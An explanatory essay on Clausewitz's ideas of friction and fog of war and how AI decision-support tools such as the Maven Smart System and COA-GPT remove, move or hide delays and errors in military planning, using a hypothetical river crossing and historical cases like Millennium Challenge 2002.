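# Friction, unreliable information and decision speed in AI-assisted military planning

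## What do friction, fog and imperfect intelligence mean in military planning?

Military planning turns an order into instructions that tell subordinate units who moves, by which road, when, with whose support, and what to do if the enemy disrupts the plan. A commander's staff plans with information that is partly missing, partly old and sometimes false. The units that carry out the plan consist of tired people and machines that break down. Armies now give their staffs software that collects reports, proposes targets and drafts plans. The main American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System. Whether such software removes these difficulties, shifts them onto other people or hides them from the commander depends first on what the difficulties are. Officers still learn an account of them that is nearly two hundred years old.

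### What Clausewitz described

Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831) was a Prussian officer who fought against Napoleon. According to Watts's *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (2004), his earliest known use of "friction" to describe the effect of reality on plans was in a letter to his future wife in September 1806. Less than three weeks later, the French beat the Prussians at Jena and Auerstedt, and Clausewitz became a prisoner. Friction later became a main theme of his unfinished book, which his widow published.

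In *On War*, Clausewitz calls war the province of danger, physical exertion, uncertainty and chance. He estimates in Book One, Chapter 3 that three-quarters of the things on which action depends are more or less uncertain, though he uses the fraction loosely to mean "most". In a less famous passage of the same chapter, he observes that facts reach a commander a few at a time, and that each one corrects some premise of the plan without overturning it. The commander then knows more than before but is less sure, and usually hesitates. This observation matters more than the estimate to anyone supplying a headquarters with data.

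In Chapter 6, Clausewitz writes that many reports in war contradict each other, more are false, and most are doubtful. He considers an officer lucky when reports conflict, because the officer then examines them more closely. An inexperienced officer is in much worse trouble when false reports support each other and add detail, until the account seems complete and he has to decide in haste. Fear makes this worse, since people believe bad news more readily than good and exaggerate it as they pass it on.

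Rosello (1991), an American intelligence officer, disputes this chapter in *Clausewitz's Contempt for Intelligence*, arguing that Clausewitz was poorly placed to judge intelligence because he fought against Napoleon. Napoleon censored newspapers, closed borders and kept reshuffling his formations, so even correct reports of their strength soon went out of date. He also had a better intelligence service than his enemies, while the Prussian general staff had about two dozen officers and no formal intelligence posts. The chapter's German title, *Nachrichten im Kriege*, is also hard to translate, because *Nachrichten* can mean news or reports as well as intelligence, which in modern usage means information that somebody has already evaluated. These points narrow the claim that "most reports are false" but do not refute it. It is most plausible for unchecked reports that arrive during a fight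 with a deceptive enemy, and staffs often have to plan from such reports.

Clausewitz discusses friction in chapter 7, where he writes, in J. J. Graham's Victorian translation, "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult." He illustrates this with an everyday journey. A traveller expects to cover two more stages before night, a few leagues with post-horses on a good road. At the next station there are no fresh horses, or only bad ones. The traveller then meets hills, a poor road and darkness, and is glad to arrive at all. *Reconsidering Clausewitz on Friction* (Garard, 2023) gives an airport version. The incoming plane is late, the gate changes, and a maintenance check adds more delay. Then the crew reaches the legal limit of its working day, and the airline cancels the flight. This version also shows that small delays can add up harmlessly for hours until they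 reach a fixed limit and the whole journey fails.

Clausewitz argues that a battalion looks like a single unit but consists of individuals, and even the least important of them can cause a delay. Friction therefore acts throughout an army, not just at a few points as in a machine, and is exposed to chance everywhere. Rain can turn a three-hour march into an eight-hour one, and fog can keep a report from reaching the general. When losses mount, the army itself begins to resist its commander, mostly through exhaustion and grief and to a lesser extent through disobedience. In Chapter 8, Clausewitz groups danger, exertion, bad information and friction in this narrower sense as "general friction", and he names only the habit of war as a way to reduce it. Peacetime exercises are a weak substitute, but they are valuable if officers meet some of the real difficulties in them.

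The word therefore has a wide and a narrow meaning in the same book, and readers have mixed them up ever since. Watts sorts the wide meaning into eight sources:

1. danger
2. physical exertion
3. uncertain and imperfect information
4. resistance within one's own forces
5. chance events
6. physical and political limits on the use of force
7. the unpredictability of an enemy who reacts
8. a mismatch between the ends of a war and its means

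Planning software mainly affects imperfect information and the internal resistance that arises in an army's headquarters. It does much less about fear or about war aims that the available means cannot achieve.

Uncertainty about the world and resistance inside one's own organisation call for different remedies. If nobody on a commander's side knows where the enemy's tanks are, somebody has to go and look, but looking again will not help if a patrol has already found them and its message is stuck in a queue. Internal resistance often causes uncertainty, however. Before Auerstedt, the Prussian army's ignorance of the enemy came in part from its own paperwork. Rosello notes that the Prussians had cavalry available to find out what Napoleon was doing, but the order sending them out went late.

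"Fog of war" is the usual modern name for this uncertainty, but Clausewitz never used the phrase. Geographical Imaginations' *The fog-horn of war* points out that his closest sentence is the one about three-quarters of the factors, which in German lie *im Nebel*, in fog (Graham's English has "clouds"). "Fog of war" became a military term later in the nineteenth century. In 1896 the British colonel Lonsdale Hale defined it as a commander's ignorance of the strength and position of both friends and foes. The inclusion of friends is important. On the Somme in 1916, for example, British telephone lines ended where no man's land began, and generals lost sight of their own infantry within minutes of an attack. The Royal Flying Corps tried to solve this by having a pilot fly low and sound a klaxon, so that the infantry would light red flares and the pilot could mark the front line on a map. This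 worked in rehearsal, but in battle the men often refused to light the flares because they drew German fire. The method was technically sound, but it failed because of danger, which is a separate source of friction.

### Planning a river crossing

Antoine-Henri Jomini, a contemporary of Clausewitz who served under Napoleon, accepted that generals could not get exact information. He advised them to prepare several courses of action, each based on a probable guess about the enemy. Rosello quotes this advice with approval, and modern staffs have built a procedure around a very similar idea. NATO's version has seven steps. Lastovka describes each of them in *Integration of AI into Tactical Planning Process*, an essay written during a Lithuanian staff course. The US Army's Military Decision-Making Process has practically the same seven steps.

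A hypothetical river crossing shows how friction, fog and imperfect intelligence work. At noon, a division commander orders a brigade of about four thousand soldiers to get its leading battalion across a river by dawn, at six the next morning. The brigade has a bridging company, whose lorries carry a floating bridge in sections.

The first step is receipt of the mission. The staff draws up a timetable, notes the obvious risks, starts building a picture of the ground and the enemy, and sends the units a warning order so they can start preparing. In the example, the mission order spends two hours in a message queue and reaches the brigade at two in the afternoon. The bridging company is changing position when the warning order goes out, and hears of it at five.

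The staff next carries out mission analysis to work out what the order requires. Some tasks are stated in the order, such as crossing by dawn, and others are implied, such as clearing the approach road and finding fuel for the lorries. Intelligence officers map the terrain and outline what the enemy may do. The brigade's figures for the river come from a survey made in August, and it has rained for four days since. According to two reports, the far bank is empty, but both are based on the same midday drone flight. One came through the division and the other through a neighbouring brigade, so they count as a single report, and an old one. Clausewitz thought reports that seem to confirm each other like this were worse than reports that contradict each other.

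The staff then develops two courses of action, meaning complete candidate plans. The northern plan uses a hard road that runs through a village to the water. The southern plan uses a bend where the river is narrower and the enemy is less likely to be watching, but the lorries must cross fields. Both plans assume sixteen bridging lorries, the number in last night's return. The mechanics know that two have broken down since the return went in, but the planners don't.

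In the fourth step, course-of-action analysis, the staff wargames each plan by talking through it move by move while one officer plays the enemy and tries to defeat it. It is now seven in the evening, and to save time the planners test each plan against only the most likely enemy response and skip the most dangerous one. A major says the bridge takes two hours to build. The lieutenant playing the enemy has doubts about soft ground at the southern bend but does not press them.

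The staff then compares the two plans by scoring them against criteria the commander has chosen, here speed, exposure to fire and surprise. The southern plan wins by two points. The scores combine a measured road distance with the major's guess about building time, and nobody can tell from the total how much depends on each.

The sixth step is the commander's decision. The brigade commander is at division headquarters until nine, then gets a fifteen-minute briefing. The commander has seen a table of scores but not the river, and chooses the southern bend.

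Last, the staff writes the orders and sends them out. One battalion works from an earlier draft with a different start time because the draft and the final order have the same file name. Company commanders receive their instructions at one in the morning and have to wake people up to pass them on.

The river was high, the field track was mud, fourteen lorries arrived, and the bridge opened at ten past eight. Nobody made a gross mistake. Some of the trouble was true uncertainty, because no one on the brigade's side knew what was on the far bank by evening. Some was plain resistance, such as the queue and the duplicate file name. The broken lorries fell between the two, because somebody in the organisation knew about them but the person deciding did not. Gaps like this cause a great deal of trouble in practice.

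A staff with sixteen hours can work through all seven steps, but one with only two hours cannot. The psychologist Gary Klein found that experienced commanders in that position tend to recognise the situation from earlier ones, think of a single plan and imagine carrying it out. Ogîgău-Neamțiu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares this method with the seven steps and notes that it fails when the new case differs from the familiar one in an important way that is hard to see.

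### The OODA loop, mission command and decision support

Arguments for faster planning usually start from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot. Boyd described a contest as a loop in which each side repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts (the OODA loop). Orienting means using experience, training and culture to make sense of what one has observed. The side that completes the loop faster changes the situation before its opponent has understood the last change. Tempo is the military term for how fast a force decides and acts relative to its opponent. How much a higher tempo helps outside a dogfight is a separate empirical question.

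In his marginal notes on Clausewitz, Boyd complained that the book was all about overcoming one's own friction, not magnifying the enemy's. Garard, who reports these notes, replies on Clausewitz's behalf that a commander unsure of the state of his own force can hardly know the enemy's well enough to disrupt it deliberately. She also stresses that feedback from each action in Boyd's decision loop serves to correct the commander's understanding of the situation, a point that popular accounts tend to omit. A side that goes through the loop quickly without making these corrections therefore gains little from its speed.

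Lastovka maps Boyd's loop onto the seven planning steps. Receiving the mission is observing, mission analysis is orienting, the three steps on courses of action are deciding, and the commander's decision and the orders are acting. The last match is doubtful, because an action in Boyd's diagram is a test against the world, and issuing an order does not yet test anything. In the river example, the action begins when the first lorry reaches the mud. Software that cuts planning from eight hours to one speeds up only what comes before that. Ogîgău-Neamțiu raises a related worry, that time gained elsewhere in the loop may not make up for poorer orientation.

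Mission command is an older way of coping with the same problem. The commander states the purpose of an operation and leaves the method to subordinates. Watts traces the habit in part to the Prussian reformer Gerhard von Scharnhorst, Clausewitz's teacher, and counts the German general staff's reliance on individual initiative as an institutional means of reducing friction. *The Finely Honed Blade* treats methods of command in general as ways to lower friction on one's own side and raise it on the enemy's. If the brigade's order had read "get tanks over by dawn so that the division can reach the road junction", a battalion commander who found the southern track impassable could have turned north to the village without waiting for permission. However, brigade headquarters might then have spent an hour not knowing where its leading battalion was. The method also depends on junior officers who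 understand the purpose and have had practice in judging for themselves.

A decision-support system is software that gathers information and offers assessments or options to a person who decides. Examples include a program that marks likely enemy positions on a map and one that drafts three courses of action for the river. The definition doesn't specify how much time or knowledge the person has to make the decision.

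How much software can help a planner depends on the kind of question. Ogîgău-Neamțiu borrows three categories from decision theory. Under certainty, the outcome follows from known inputs, as when an engineer checks a tank's weight against a bridge's limit. Under risk, the outcome varies but past data give usable odds, as with the share of lorries likely to break down on a night march. Under uncertainty, neither the possible outcomes nor their odds are known, as when an enemy may have emptied the far bank as a lure. Ogîgău-Neamțiu expects software to be strongest under certainty, useful under risk and much weaker under uncertainty, because a capable opponent studies the patterns a prediction relies on and breaks them. This argument is based on existing literature, not a new experiment. It explains why a tool can be excellent at one line of a plan and poor at the next, though both lines may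 look the same to a commander on the screen.

### Removing, moving and hiding friction

Gardner (2024) argues in *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War* that new technology appears to reduce some kinds of friction while it amplifies others and may introduce new ones. Checking this claim against a particular tool requires tracing specific delays and errors. Garard's reading of Clausewitz supports this approach because it treats friction as a condition of acting in war, not as a removable object. On that reading, a tool can only remove, move or hide particular delays or mistakes. Whether the whole condition could ever disappear is a larger dispute.

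Before the brigade bought any software, a captain spent ninety minutes on the telephone each evening collecting numbers for the bridging lorries. Now a program reads them from the units' maintenance logs.

The program removes friction if the delay or error no longer occurs at all. Testing this requires comparing the total hours and mistakes of everyone the plan affects, from the staff to the drivers, before and after the change, because timing the staff alone cannot show whether the total has fallen.

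An AI tool moves friction if the delay or error now occurs at another step or falls on other people. For example, it might save a captain ninety minutes a night but require twenty mechanics to spend five minutes each, a hundred minutes in total, typing faults into the log in the dark and cold. Planners can check for this by finding out who now does the work or meets the error, and asking them. Moving a burden can still be worthwhile, such as when it shifts work from an overloaded headquarters at the worst hour to people who have the time.

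The program hides friction if a delay or error still occurs but the person deciding no longer sees it. Suppose two lorries break down at four in the afternoon and the mechanics don't update the log until midnight. At nine in the evening, the commander's screen still shows sixteen lorries in green. A captain checking by telephone might have heard a pause, or got no answer from the bridging company, and would have warned the commander that the number was unreliable. To test for this, an evaluator must ask the commander at the moment of decision what might be wrong with the plan, record the answer, and later compare it with what others in the brigade knew at that hour and with what happened at the river. The program hid a fault if the old telephone arrangement would have brought it to the commander's attention and the new one did not.

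Comparing the tool with the old arrangement keeps the test fair, because human staffs hide friction too, as the brigade's table of scores did without any software. A single tool can save the captain time, add to the mechanics' work and leave the commander with a wrong number, all on the same night. Any log will show the hours saved, but hidden friction is much harder to establish. Few headquarters write down what the commander believed before the operation began, and afterwards people remember doubts about the mud that they may not have had.

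## Could better information remove friction altogether?

In the 1990s, several senior American officers thought information technology could remove most of the friction in war. The Gulf War of 1991 had been short and one-sided, and satellites, radar aircraft and data links were improving quickly. The best-known optimist was Admiral William Owens, then Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

### The optimists of the 1990s

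Owens proposed a "system of systems" in which sensors would watch a wide area in all weather, computers would turn the sensor data into a shared picture and then into orders, and accurate weapons would carry out the orders. In *The Emerging U.S. System-of-Systems* (1996), he promised less fog and friction but not omniscience, and accepted that weapons would still fail and people would still make mistakes. He went further in his introduction to Johnson and Libicki's *Dominant Battlespace Knowledge* (1995), where he expected "near perfect" matching of units to missions, and knowledge that extended to the enemy's plan of operations. In *Lifting the Fog of War* (2000), he wrote that the new technology challenged "the hoary dictums about the fog and friction of war" (quoted in Elward's *The Fog of War*, 2010). The book's reviewer in Publishers Weekly thought he was optimistic about eliminating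 fog and friction.

Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka set out the theory behind this idea in 1998, under the name network-centric warfare. In this theory, every unit reports what it sees to a common network and sees the combined picture, so scattered units can coordinate without waiting for headquarters. *An Emerging Military Response to the Information Age* calls the result "speed of command", meaning the conversion of better information into action. Elward traces the method to the combat information centres of British and American warships in the Second World War, and the theory to business writing about firms that compete on speed.

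Marine colonel T. X. Hammes objected early on, in *War Isn't A Rational Business*, that Cebrowski and Garstka relied on business studies to support a prediction of total dominance on the battlefield. The objection has force because a retailer's customers, unlike an enemy in war, do not usually try to corrupt the information it relies on.

### Why Watts thought friction would last

Barry Watts, a retired US Air Force officer, published his reply in the same year as Owens's paper. The two men disagreed less than readers tend to assume. Owens wrote that what counts is how much fog and friction one side suffers relative to the other, and Watts agreed. They differed over how far a force could reduce its own fog and friction, and Watts thought the hope of bringing them near zero was a distraction.

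Watts also supplied some of the best evidence for Owens's view. In 1991, American F-15 fighters, mostly with help from radar aircraft, shot down 28 Iraqi fighters without losing one. American crews later flew F-15s with a new data link against essentially the same combination of fighters and radar aircraft that had won in 1991. The link showed each pilot who was friendly, who was hostile and which target each wingman had chosen. The crews with the link won by four to one or better. Watts accepted this as a real gain, but expected the outcome to depend on the pilots' thinking again once both sides had the link.

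His argument that friction will persist begins with those brains. Researchers reconstructed 112 air engagements over Southeast Asia from December 1971 to January 1973. Of the crews shot down on both sides, 81 per cent either never noticed the attack or noticed it too late to respond. In a large simulator trial that began in 1981, knowing where everyone was, and where they would be next, affected the outcome more than anything else. This was true even though one side had long-range missiles and often had permission to fire from beyond visual range. Many analysts had expected such missiles to make this awareness matter less.

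Fatigue also limits how much better information can help. In the last hours of the 1991 ground war, the US VII Corps stopped at half past one in the morning, although the offensive officially ended at eight. Its leaders had barely slept for four days. The army historian Richard Swain compared this with an observation about Confederate troops in the 1860s, who could stand almost anything for four days but broke down on the fifth. Two armies are weak evidence for a fixed limit, and Watts concedes that units which organise their sleep can last longer. It is safer to say that a tired person under fire can absorb only so much information, and that more data may make things worse.

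Watts next draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central planner could collect all the knowledge an economy uses, because it is scattered among millions of people. Some of that knowledge is tacit, meaning people use it without being able to state it. A pilot who has flown with the same wingman for a year knows how that wingman will react in trouble, but could not enter this in a database.

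Other knowledge does not exist yet when the commander wants it. When the fighting stopped in February 1991, nobody could say whether the coalition had destroyed enough of Iraq's Republican Guard to stop it threatening its neighbours. Western analysts were still arguing about this in 1993. The answer came in October 1994, when Guard units with surviving tanks moved towards Kuwait again. Better satellites in 1991 would have counted the tanks more accurately, but the answer also depended on a decision that Saddam Hussein had not yet made. Watts admits that an analogy with economics proves nothing by itself, and this case is stronger evidence for his view.

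The last argument concerns small causes with large effects. In the early nineteenth century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the position of everything in the universe and the forces acting on it, and could therefore calculate the whole future. Later mathematicians found that some systems defeat such a calculation unless the starting measurements are perfect. Watts uses a one-line example:

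x(next) = k · x · (1 − x)

Here x is a number between 0 and 1, and k is a constant between 1 and 4. Each result goes back into the formula. With k set at 2, starting values of 0.300 and 0.301 both settle at 0.5. With k at 4, the two runs still agree closely after three steps, at about 0.994 and 0.996, but after ten steps they are at about 0.04 and 0.62. The calculation involves no randomness, but anyone who measured the starting value to only two decimal places could not usefully predict the result after ten steps.

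Watts reports that James Dewar, James Gillogly and Mario Juncosa of the RAND Corporation found similar behaviour in a simple computer model of a land battle. Each side loses troops in proportion to the other's strength and calls for reinforcements when its position gets bad enough. With 830 Blue troops, the model behaves as one would expect, and Red starts winning once it has about 2,700. With 500 Blue troops, the results are erratic. Red can win with 884 troops and lose with 1,623, and the winner changes repeatedly in between. The erratic results generally disappeared when the researchers fixed the timing of reinforcements in advance, so they came from decisions that responded to the state of the battle.

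The three researchers warned against assuming that real battles work this way, but Watts goes further. His argument rules out Laplace's kind of certainty, but it shows much less about how well a staff can forecast the next twelve hours. Weather is a standard example of such a system. Detailed forecasts fail within about two weeks, but a forecast of tomorrow's rain is still useful to a brigade that has to cross a river.

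### The body count and Millennium Challenge

Two episodes from American military history show what happened when large organisations relied on better information.

Robert McNamara brought systematic cost and performance analysis from the Ford Motor Company to the US Defense Department when he took charge of it in 1961. This worked tolerably well for budgets, but in Vietnam captured ground meant little, so the number of enemy dead became a leading measure of progress. Gallitelli (2025) writes in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* that units exaggerated enemy deaths and played down their own to please their superiors, and that even an honest count would not have shown how long the Viet Cong were willing to go on, which the Americans most needed to know. According to Douglas Kinnard's book *The War Managers*, which Gallitelli cites, only 2 per cent of American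 commanders thought the body count was an effective measure of success.

Gallitelli also retells an apocryphal story in which Pentagon officials feed every number they have into a computer in 1967 and ask when they will win. The answer is that they won in 1965.

The body count is a reasonable test of the belief that a headquarters with more numbers is less uncertain. Units still had doubts about the war, but reports to Washington gave a precise total that hid those doubts. The count is not a fair test of Owens's sensors, because people inflated it to get promoted, and radar returns don't have that source of error.

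The Millennium Challenge 2002 exercise came closer to testing Owens's vision. US Joint Forces Command ran it in July and August, partly live and partly in simulation, with about 13,500 participants and a budget of about 250 million dollars. The Blue side had networked sensors and new planning methods. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red, the forces of an unnamed state in the Persian Gulf.

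After Blue sent an ultimatum, Van Riper decided to strike first. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that Blue would have no radio traffic to intercept. He then overwhelmed the fleet's defences with missiles launched from land, ships and aircraft, along with swarms of small boats. Accounts differ on the total, but Red sank at least sixteen ships in the simulation, including an aircraft carrier.

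The controllers refloated the fleet and continued the exercise. They then restricted Red, for instance by forbidding it to fire on certain transport aircraft and making it expose its air-defence radars. Van Riper gave up his command during the exercise and complained that the organisers had scripted a Blue victory. General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, replied that the purpose was to try out concepts and that thousands of live troops had scheduled tasks to perform. Defenders of the exercise also argued that the simulation had unfairly placed the fleet too close to shore. Micah Zenko reports in *Red Team* (2015) that the command admitted in its own final review that it had restricted Red's freedom to the point where the outcome was scripted.

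The simulated attack showed that Blue's method depended on an enemy who used radios, and that Red found this out before Blue did. Because the ship positions were doubtful, it couldn't show how often such an attack would succeed at sea. The controllers had sound practical reasons for refloating the fleet, but once Red was restricted, the exercise could no longer test whether Blue's information advantage would survive an opponent free to choose its own tactics. The attack was the most useful event of the three weeks, but the final result didn't reflect it.

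The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq did not settle the question either. In 2004, Watts saw the troubled occupation of Iraq as clear evidence that friction persisted. A year later, in the foreword to the Office of Force Transformation's *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare*, Cebrowski called progress in both countries "most encouraging". Cebrowski was judging how well the networks helped units fight, while Watts was asking whether military success had produced a stable country.

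### Which of these limits does AI weaken?

AI most clearly reduces the friction that comes from limited human attention. Software can watch a hundred video feeds on the fifth day as well as on the first, but the people working with it may not get any rest. Drawing on experience as an A-10 attack pilot, Hughes (2020) explains in *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines* that as aircraft became easier to fly, air forces gave pilots more sensors and weapons to manage. Bombers that once needed nearly a dozen crew now fly with two. Organisations often use labour-saving tools to ask more of fewer people, which moves some of the friction to them.

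AI can also gather more of the scattered knowledge than Watts expected in the 1990s. He accepted that computers might collect facts that somebody had already recorded, but doubted that they would get far with the rest. Language models can now read patrol reports, maintenance remarks and chat messages that databases could not use. If a mechanic in the river example writes "two bridging lorries dead, parts Thursday" in a message, software can find it and correct the plan. Software can't do this if the mechanic writes nothing down, or if the knowledge depends on a decision that nobody has made.

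AI can warn planners when small causes could have large effects, but it is less able to remove the problem. With enough computing power, a planner can run a battle model thousands of times with slightly different starting values. In the RAND model, the planner would find that the result is stable with 830 Blue troops and close to random with 500. The planner still couldn't predict the winner with 500 troops, but would know not to rely on that plan.

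Together these gains make a serious case that AI reduces uncertainty. Better collection and checking could have fixed most of what went wrong at the river, where the staff had an old survey, a wrong count of lorries and two reports from one drone flight. These errors had nothing to do with chaos theory. The data-link trials also show that better information can change results by a large factor, even against skilled opponents who were trying to win. Compagnoni (2023) takes the case to its limit in *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, speculating that a machine far more intelligent than any person would come close to Laplace's imagined intelligence and suffer no friction compared with humans. Even he accepts Watts's point that small mismatches between a model and the world would keep the machine's knowledge imperfect.

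The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay doubt that such gains would make people less important. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they treat AI as a technology that makes prediction easier, where prediction means filling in missing information from available data. A decision also needs the data themselves and judgement, which means deciding what outcomes are worth. Easier prediction makes both more valuable, just as cheaper printers raise the demand for ink. A program may estimate a 70 per cent chance that the far bank is empty, but somebody still has to decide how many soldiers to risk to get the division across by dawn. Commanders face more such choices when estimates are easier to get.

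They argue that full automation suits tasks with good data and clear goals, such as routine administration, but is dangerous when the goal is clear and the data are poor, because the machine then does the wrong thing efficiently. They also expect opponents to attack the data, because using AI makes a force more dependent on its data.

MIT Technology Review (2001) replied to Owens that financial traders see nearly the same data at the same moment and still take opposite sides of every trade. The comparison is loose, since a buyer and a seller may agree about the future but want different things. But that also supports Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument that judgement matters, because a forecast cannot determine what traders should want.

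One part of their argument needs updating, because planning programs now propose and rank whole courses of action, and their rankings already reflect somebody's judgement. Gallitelli, an Italian army major, examines one example, COA-GPT, an experimental US Army program that uses a language model to draft courses of action and tests them in a simulation. A plan gains ten points for destroying an enemy unit or taking key ground and loses ten when a friendly unit is destroyed or retreats. Losing one friendly unit to destroy one enemy unit therefore scores zero, the same as doing nothing. Few commanders would regard those outcomes as equal, and which is better depends on the purpose of the operation.

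Gallitelli argues that this scoring leaves out friction entirely. The program treats every unit's location as known and every action's effect as clear and measurable. He compares its count of enemy losses to the Vietnam body count, because a plan can score well on that measure and still be bad for the war effort. This is a fair criticism of a prototype's scoring, but not of AI planning in general. Gallitelli's own remedy is more software, which would represent enemy positions as probabilities and give each plan a confidence estimate and a range of risk.

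Hughes is more pessimistic and expects AI to thicken the fog of war. He fears that it will add to the load on individuals, that faster weapons will leave people too little time to question a machine's recommendation, and that commanders will have to guess how machines on both sides interpret events. He cites a RAND wargame in which one side withdrew forces to calm a crisis and the machines tended to treat the withdrawal as an opportunity to advance. Hughes was writing about the pattern-recognition systems of 2020. Current language models can discuss why an enemy might pull back, so his claim that machines have no grasp of intentions is weaker now. His point about deception holds up better. Researchers had already used a few strips of tape to make a driverless car misread a stop sign as a 45-mile-an-hour limit, and an enemy can use similar methods against many sensors at once.

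### When the opponent reacts

More data can give a staff the facts it has missed, but it may not remove uncertainty about choices the enemy has yet to make, because the enemy may make them in response to what the staff does with its data.

Suppose the brigade has a 90 per cent chance of crossing the river where there is no enemy reserve and a 30 per cent chance where there is one. The enemy has a single reserve and two crossings to guard. If the brigade does not know where the reserve is, it can toss a coin and expect to succeed 60 per cent of the time (half of 90 plus half of 30). If the reserve has run out of fuel, a drone that finds it raises the chance to 90 per cent.

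Now suppose the reserve has fuel and can reach either crossing before dawn. Even knowing its exact position at noon is little help in predicting where it will be at six in the morning, so each side has to guess what the other will do. The brigade does best to choose a crossing at random and conceal its preparations, which brings its chance of success back to 60 per cent. If its software always recommends the crossing with the higher score, and the enemy learns to reproduce the score, the reserve will be waiting there and the chance falls to 30 per cent.

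Owens replied that his system would let American forces learn faster than an opponent and act before the opponent could respond. In the example, a brigade that finds the reserve and crosses before the reserve can move regains its 90 per cent. The data-link trials support his argument for fights lasting a few minutes, in which the other side has no time to invent a new method. The argument looks weaker for longer contests. Watts cites an analyst of air-combat trials in the late 1970s who found that small advantages in equipment tended to disappear in the long run as the opposing pilots adapted.

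## What do AI planning tools do, and where do they save time?

Much of the delay in a headquarters arises because staff officers spend hours finding reports, copying them from one computer system to another and working out which version is current. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, estimated that analysts once spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. His estimate appears in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS. Cukor helped build the replacement, so he is not a neutral source, but his estimate suggests that AI tools save the most time on gathering data.

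### From a drone video to a fire order

Project Maven started in 2017, when American drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. Google worked on it at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor. The project's image-recognition models now feed the Maven Smart System, which shows their results on a map alongside other intelligence.

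*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, lists six functions of a military decision-support system: ingest, generate, enable, automate, share and interface. Suppose that the brigade at the river has Maven, and that a drone films a rocket launcher under some trees on the far bank.

The system stores the video with its time and place, alongside radio intercepts, satellite images, weather reports and the positions of friendly units. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. The system then produces information for each user. An image-recognition model draws a yellow box around the launcher, and an intelligence analyst confirms or rejects the label. A fires officer, who directs artillery and missiles, sees the same launcher with a priority and a ranked list of units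 that could hit it. A logistics planner sees which of those units are running short of ammunition.

Users can also build their own displays and decide which steps run in sequence and which run in parallel, a function CSET calls "enable". Once an officer approves the strike, the system fills in the fire order and sends it to an artillery battery. It shares the target with other headquarters and with allies, leaving out anything they aren't cleared to see. It also connects directly to the older system the US Army uses to control its guns, so nobody has to retype the coordinates.

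Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this path used to run through eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Every transfer took time and gave somebody a chance to mistype a grid reference. A direct link removes that delay and that source of error. But the analyst still takes as long to check the yellow box, and a model that searches every video produces many more boxes, so some of the work moves from searching to checking.

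### Four techniques that fail in different ways

Maven and similar tools combine several kinds of software. On the screen their results can look alike, although they go wrong for different reasons.

Image recognition models learn from labelled pictures and give each new object a label and a confidence score. They can fail when new pictures differ from the ones they learned from. A model trained on pictures of tanks in a European winter may miss tanks in a desert, and one trained on sharp images may do badly with blurred ones. Soldiers testing Maven noticed that a model got worse as the weather changed, and asked the developers to improve it. The confidence score would not have been a reliable warning, because such models sometimes give a wrong label with high confidence.

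Data fusion joins records about the same thing from different sources. If the drone detects a launcher and an antenna picks up a radio signal at the same spot, fusion combines both into one map symbol. The usual mistakes are merging two launchers into one, splitting one into two, or leaving an old position on the map. Fusion software can also count one observation twice, as the river staff did with two reports from a single drone flight, unless every record carries its provenance (where it came from, when, and who changed it).

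Optimisation searches for the best way to share out limited resources. Suppose battery A can hit the first of two targets in 4 minutes and the second in 5, while battery B needs 6 and 12. Giving A its quicker target leaves B with the one that takes it 12 minutes, for a total of 16. Swapping the targets cuts the total to 11. With twenty batteries and twenty targets there are more than two billion billion possible pairings, and good algorithms find the best one without trying them all. The arithmetic is reliable, but the quality of the answer depends on the goal and limits people enter. If battery A has no suitable rockets left and nobody has recorded this, the program will produce a schedule that the battery cannot carry out.

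In Maven, language models answer questions about documents, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. They can leave out an important line or invent a plausible one, and a fluent summary gives the reader little reason to suspect either error. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would therefore limit them to narrow tasks, such as preparing versions of an order that allies are allowed to read. An unnamed official quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* says image recognition made targeting ten times faster and language models made it another five times faster, but gives no trial or method behind either number.

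### Twenty people against two thousand

The most famous claim for Maven comes from the 18th Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters that deploys at short notice. The corps first tried Maven in August 2020, without much success, and then improved it through the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Probasco (2024) reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* that the corps had matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's time-critical targeting cell, which many regard as the most efficient in American history. The corps had about 20 people in its cell, compared with more than 2,000 in the 2003 cell.

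People now usually shorten this to "20 people did the work of 2,000", which leaves out several differences. The corps was firing at practice targets, whereas the 2003 cell was fighting a war. The 20 are the people inside a cell, while the 2,000 seems to include everyone who supported one. At least 21 companies helped to develop Maven, and their engineers are not among the 20. Satellites and data links also improved over those two decades, so Maven cannot account for the whole change. Sources also disagree on the date, with Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco giving 2022 and CSIS giving the exercises of 2023–24.

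Probasco based the account on interviews and on watching one exercise, and left out details of a system still in use. The account doesn't define "performance" or report how often either cell chose a wrong target, so the number measures staffing, not accuracy or harm to civilians. Still, even if the true ratio were only ten to one, the corps would have eliminated a lot of searching and copying.

Army leaders hoped to go further and choose or dismiss a thousand targets an hour. If twenty people shared this work equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per target.

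According to CSIS, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began in February 2026. That was ten times what had been possible before. Stanley (2026) told Congress in May that Maven had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting across Central Command's region from weeks to hours. Harper reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) that Stanley later put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These are counts of output from the official in charge of the program, but they leave little doubt that targeting got much faster.

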